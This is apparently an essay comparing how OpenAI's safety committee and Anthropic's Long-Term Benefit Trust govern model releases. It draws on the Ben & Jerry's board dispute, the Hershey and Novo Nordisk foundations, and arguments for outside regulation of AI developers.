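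| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| How it learns of problems | The chair attends all board and committee meetings | It receives risk reports after executives approve them, and regular briefings |
| Can it stop a release directly? | Yes | Only when the marginal risk argument plays a major role |
| What company directors must consider | Only the mission, on safety and security | The mission, investors and other people affected |
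| How its safety powers can change | The Foundation must give California advance notice of material changes | Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Trust |

If a model were due for release next week, OpenAI's committee could stop it, while Anthropic's trustees would normally have to persuade the directors or begin replacing them. OpenAI's arrangement is therefore better designed for such an emergency. But Anthropic's trustees are more independent of their company's board, so they might be more willing to use a similar power if they had it.

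### When rivals carry on

Anthropic's collective action argument is about the last of the five premises, and a simple calculation shows when it works. Suppose a company pauses, rivals take over a fraction *d* of the work it would have done, and each unit of that work is *k* times as dangerous in their hands. For every unit of risk the company removes by pausing, rivals add *dk*, so the pause makes the world safer only if *dk* is less than 1.

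If rivals take over 40% of the work and are twice as dangerous, they add back 0.8 units of risk for each unit the pause removes, so the pause still reduces risk slightly. If they take over 60%, they add back 1.2 units, and the pause increases risk. Nobody knows the real values of *d* and *k*, and a developer that wants to continue has an obvious reason to believe its rivals are quick and careless.

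The calculation leaves out how one company's example affects others. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, adds that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If a burdensome promise makes rivals more careful, it lowers *k*. Withdrawing the promise could have the opposite effect, because other companies may conclude that they can drop theirs too.

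A leading developer has a stronger reason to pause than one in a crowded race. If nobody else can soon build a comparable model, *d* is close to zero for a while, and a delay gives everyone time to prepare. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay when it has a significant lead follows this logic. But rivals can shorten a lead by hiring the leader's engineers, and Fried and Reiter think fear of losing engineers may discourage OpenAI's guardians from stopping promising work.

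### Guardians who do too little

The usual criticism of mission guardians is that they will give way to people who want profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned chapter published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, applies this criticism to Anthropic and OpenAI. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies lose their social commitments over time.

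In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by doing something harmful. Suppose the shares are worth $100 and the bidder offers $110. A shareholder who dislikes the harm may still accept, because one small holder's choice almost certainly won't decide the outcome and refusing would cost $10 a share. If most shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore adopt the harmful policy before a bidder appears.

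Anthropic's founders can block a takeover with their special share, which mostly rules out the route Hart and Zingales describe. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter describes another, through staff and suppliers who own equity, whom it calls "superstakeholders". An employee paid only a salary mainly wants the company to survive, but one who also owns $2 million of shares gains another $2 million if a risky product doubles the share price. Skilled researchers can leave for another job and a cloud company can withhold computers, so both have more power than an investor who has already invested.

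The chapter offers this as a speculative explanation for the staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023. The share sale that the dismissal had put at risk went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

The chapter considers two ways to change these incentives. One is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety targets. But the targets would be hard to measure, and the damage from today's research might appear long after a typical three-year award had paid out. Directors under pressure might also set easy targets, so the chapter suggests an outside referee such as Anthropic's Trust.

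A company could also pay staff in cash and raise money through loans that investors might forgive if it met its social goals, or convert into shares if the founders abandoned its mission. Existing shareholders who had encouraged the founders to abandon the mission would then lose money. Few investors want to lend on such terms, especially in the amounts an AI developer needs.

Anthropic can now afford to pay safety staff mostly in cash without special loans, though this would not change the shares employees already own. The February policy change fits the prediction of drift, but the reasons Anthropic gave concern rival companies more than its own staff or investors. If those were the real reasons, paying staff differently would not have prevented the change.

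### Guardians who do too much: Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter think critics have neglected the opposite danger. Guardians who have no measurable target and are hard for investors to replace may both harm investors and defeat their own aims. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", and their main example is Ben & Jerry's.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it partly to support social causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board of eleven directors. Unilever chose two of them. The other nine were independent directors who chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them.

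Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran finance and operations. The independent board looked after the company's social mission, donations and brand integrity, and it could stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways it reasonably thought damaged that integrity. The line between social and business decisions was unclear.

The arrangement worked tolerably for about two decades. According to the board, it objected in 2008 to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept it open. Tensions were frequent, and the directors sometimes considered suing, but the two sides settled their disputes in private.

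A dispute about Israel ended this. Avi Zinger, a local businessman, had made and sold the ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s, including in territories that Israel captured in 1967. Activists began pressing the board to end sales in those territories around 2014. Anuradha Mittal, who became the board's chair in 2018, took a strong interest in the issue, and in July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements. Zinger kept selling there because Israeli law did not allow him to refuse customers based on where they lived.

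On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a sentence promising that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent directors told the press the same day that they had not agreed to this.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Zinger and some of Unilever's investors sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to end a licence that had eighteen months left to run, but Zinger ended up owning the local business.

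The directors sued Unilever a few days later. In the settlement, Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to give $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choices, and an arbitrator found that reasonable. The directors sued again in November 2024.

Unilever finished separating its ice cream business in December 2025. The new owner, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting time already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the owner had chosen. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes. Rights that had seemed secure for 25 years failed in practice within weeks of a change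 of owner, which is a warning about both the first premise and how guardians behave.

Fried and Reiter's account of the damage calls for some caution. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results that month. Gioino gives a larger fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when Unilever had other troubles too. When its chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, Reuters connected this with a failed deal and the arrival of an activist investor. The directors also had some success. They obtained money for causes they supported, and Zinger did not get the English version of the brand name, but they did not achieve their main aim of stopping the sales.

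Like the attempt to dismiss Altman, their decision was a drastic step that other people could reverse. Fried and Reiter add that several OpenAI researchers known for their concern about safety later left to start competitors. Both criticisms may therefore apply to the same guardians, who do little for years because their only strong power is so disruptive, and then use it badly. Smaller powers they can use often, such as requiring another month of tests, should reduce both risks. OpenAI's committee has a power of this kind.

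### Hershey, Novo Nordisk and what three companies can prove

Supporters of mission guardians might point to more encouraging examples. A charitable trust controls about 80% of the votes at The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company known for its diabetes drugs. Both companies have public investors and have done well commercially, and the people who run the trust and the foundation answer to no shareholder.

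Fried and Reiter explain why these are weak comparisons. The Hershey trust supports a school, so its trustees want the company to make money and pay dividends. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also benefits from higher profit, because it uses money from the company to support medical research and other causes. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trustees, however, may have to ask their companies to give up profit, because a model could earn billions of dollars and still be too dangerous to release. The Danish and American examples are good evidence that a foundation can keep control for a long time, but they don't show whether it would use that control against investors.

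Fried and Reiter find only three companies that combine outside investors who want returns with guardians whose mission may sharply conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies such as Patagonia and Bosch also have social aims and unusual owners, but they have no outside investors who want returns. Anthropic is the only one of the three that has avoided a crisis, and the only one whose stockholders can override the guardians.

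Three companies are too few to prove much. If every company with irremovable guardians had a one-in-four chance of a serious crisis, two such companies would still both have one about 6% of the time. Ben & Jerry's lasted about 21 years before its crisis and OpenAI's for-profit business lasted about four. That is two crises in roughly 25 company-years, and at that rate a company would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through any five years without one. Anthropic's record without a crisis is therefore weak evidence about the override.

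The comparison is also more likely to include the guardians' failures than their successes. A public fight leaves lawsuits and news stories, while a director who quietly persuades managers to change a plan leaves almost no record. The Waterbury factory is known mainly because the directors mentioned it in a later lawsuit. Ordinary boards make disastrous decisions too, and Fried and Reiter do not compare how often this happens. Their cases show that guardians can backfire badly, but are much weaker evidence of how often they will or whether companies would be safer without them.

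Fried and Reiter do not expect a new crisis at OpenAI soon. Its current directors probably got their seats partly because they seemed likely to act differently from the old board, and its rivals are close enough that stopping OpenAI alone would achieve less. Fried is more worried about the successors of today's guardians, whom nobody can predict. He told Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for ten or fifteen years.

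### When lasting control protects careless leaders

If the people in control stop caring about safety, every right that protects them from greedy investors also protects them from investors, staff and officials who want them to be more careful. Bebchuk and Kastiel made a similar objection to founders keeping special votes forever, but they were mainly concerned with shareholders losing money. A careless AI developer could also harm people who never bought its shares.

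At Anthropic, the founders' special share and their likely say over the seventh board seat would limit how well the Trust could check them. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by HeadTopics, thinks the Trust can hold the company accountable on safety only up to a point. At OpenAI, if the Foundation's board became careless, it could appoint new members who were also careless.

Defenders of lasting control can reply that Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so the other trustees can quickly replace a poor one. Short terms do not help if most trustees become complacent together, and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests that they may also keep trustees from developing much loyalty to the role. Studies have found that foundation-owned companies do better when the foundation's directors think of themselves almost as owners.

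Another reply is that openness can make up for the lack of accountability to voters. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with most staff, lets employees report breaches of the policy anonymously, and says it will not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, it also has an outside reviewer check whether it followed its own procedures. These measures would make carelessness easier to notice. However, the same leaders could withdraw them with the board's approval, and the reviewer does not judge whether the company's decisions were safe.

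The attorneys general of California and Delaware act as a check on OpenAI that its leaders cannot remove. Anthropic has no such check, though Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the staff or political support to use their power effectively.

The most convincing reply is that outside regulation should do what internal control cannot. A law that applied to every leading developer would still bind a company after its leaders changed their minds, and would reduce the fear that a careful company will lose to a careless one. Anthropic recommends in its own policy that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is good enough. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter reaches a similar conclusion, and Fried and Reiter warn regulators not to rely on companies to appoint strong guardians voluntarily.

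California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. California's law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change, which is roughly what Anthropic did in February. Such a law makes it harder to abandon a safety rule in secret, but does not specify which rules a company must keep.

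Regulation also changes with elections, and Anthropic cited the lack of regulation as a reason for weakening its own promise. Guardians inside a company could be useful when governments are unwilling to act, or when a regulator needs information about a model that the public has not seen. They would be more useful if the safety rules they oversee were as hard to change as their own right to appoint directors. Anthropic could start by requiring the board to get the Trust's consent, instead of just consulting it, before weakening the policy.
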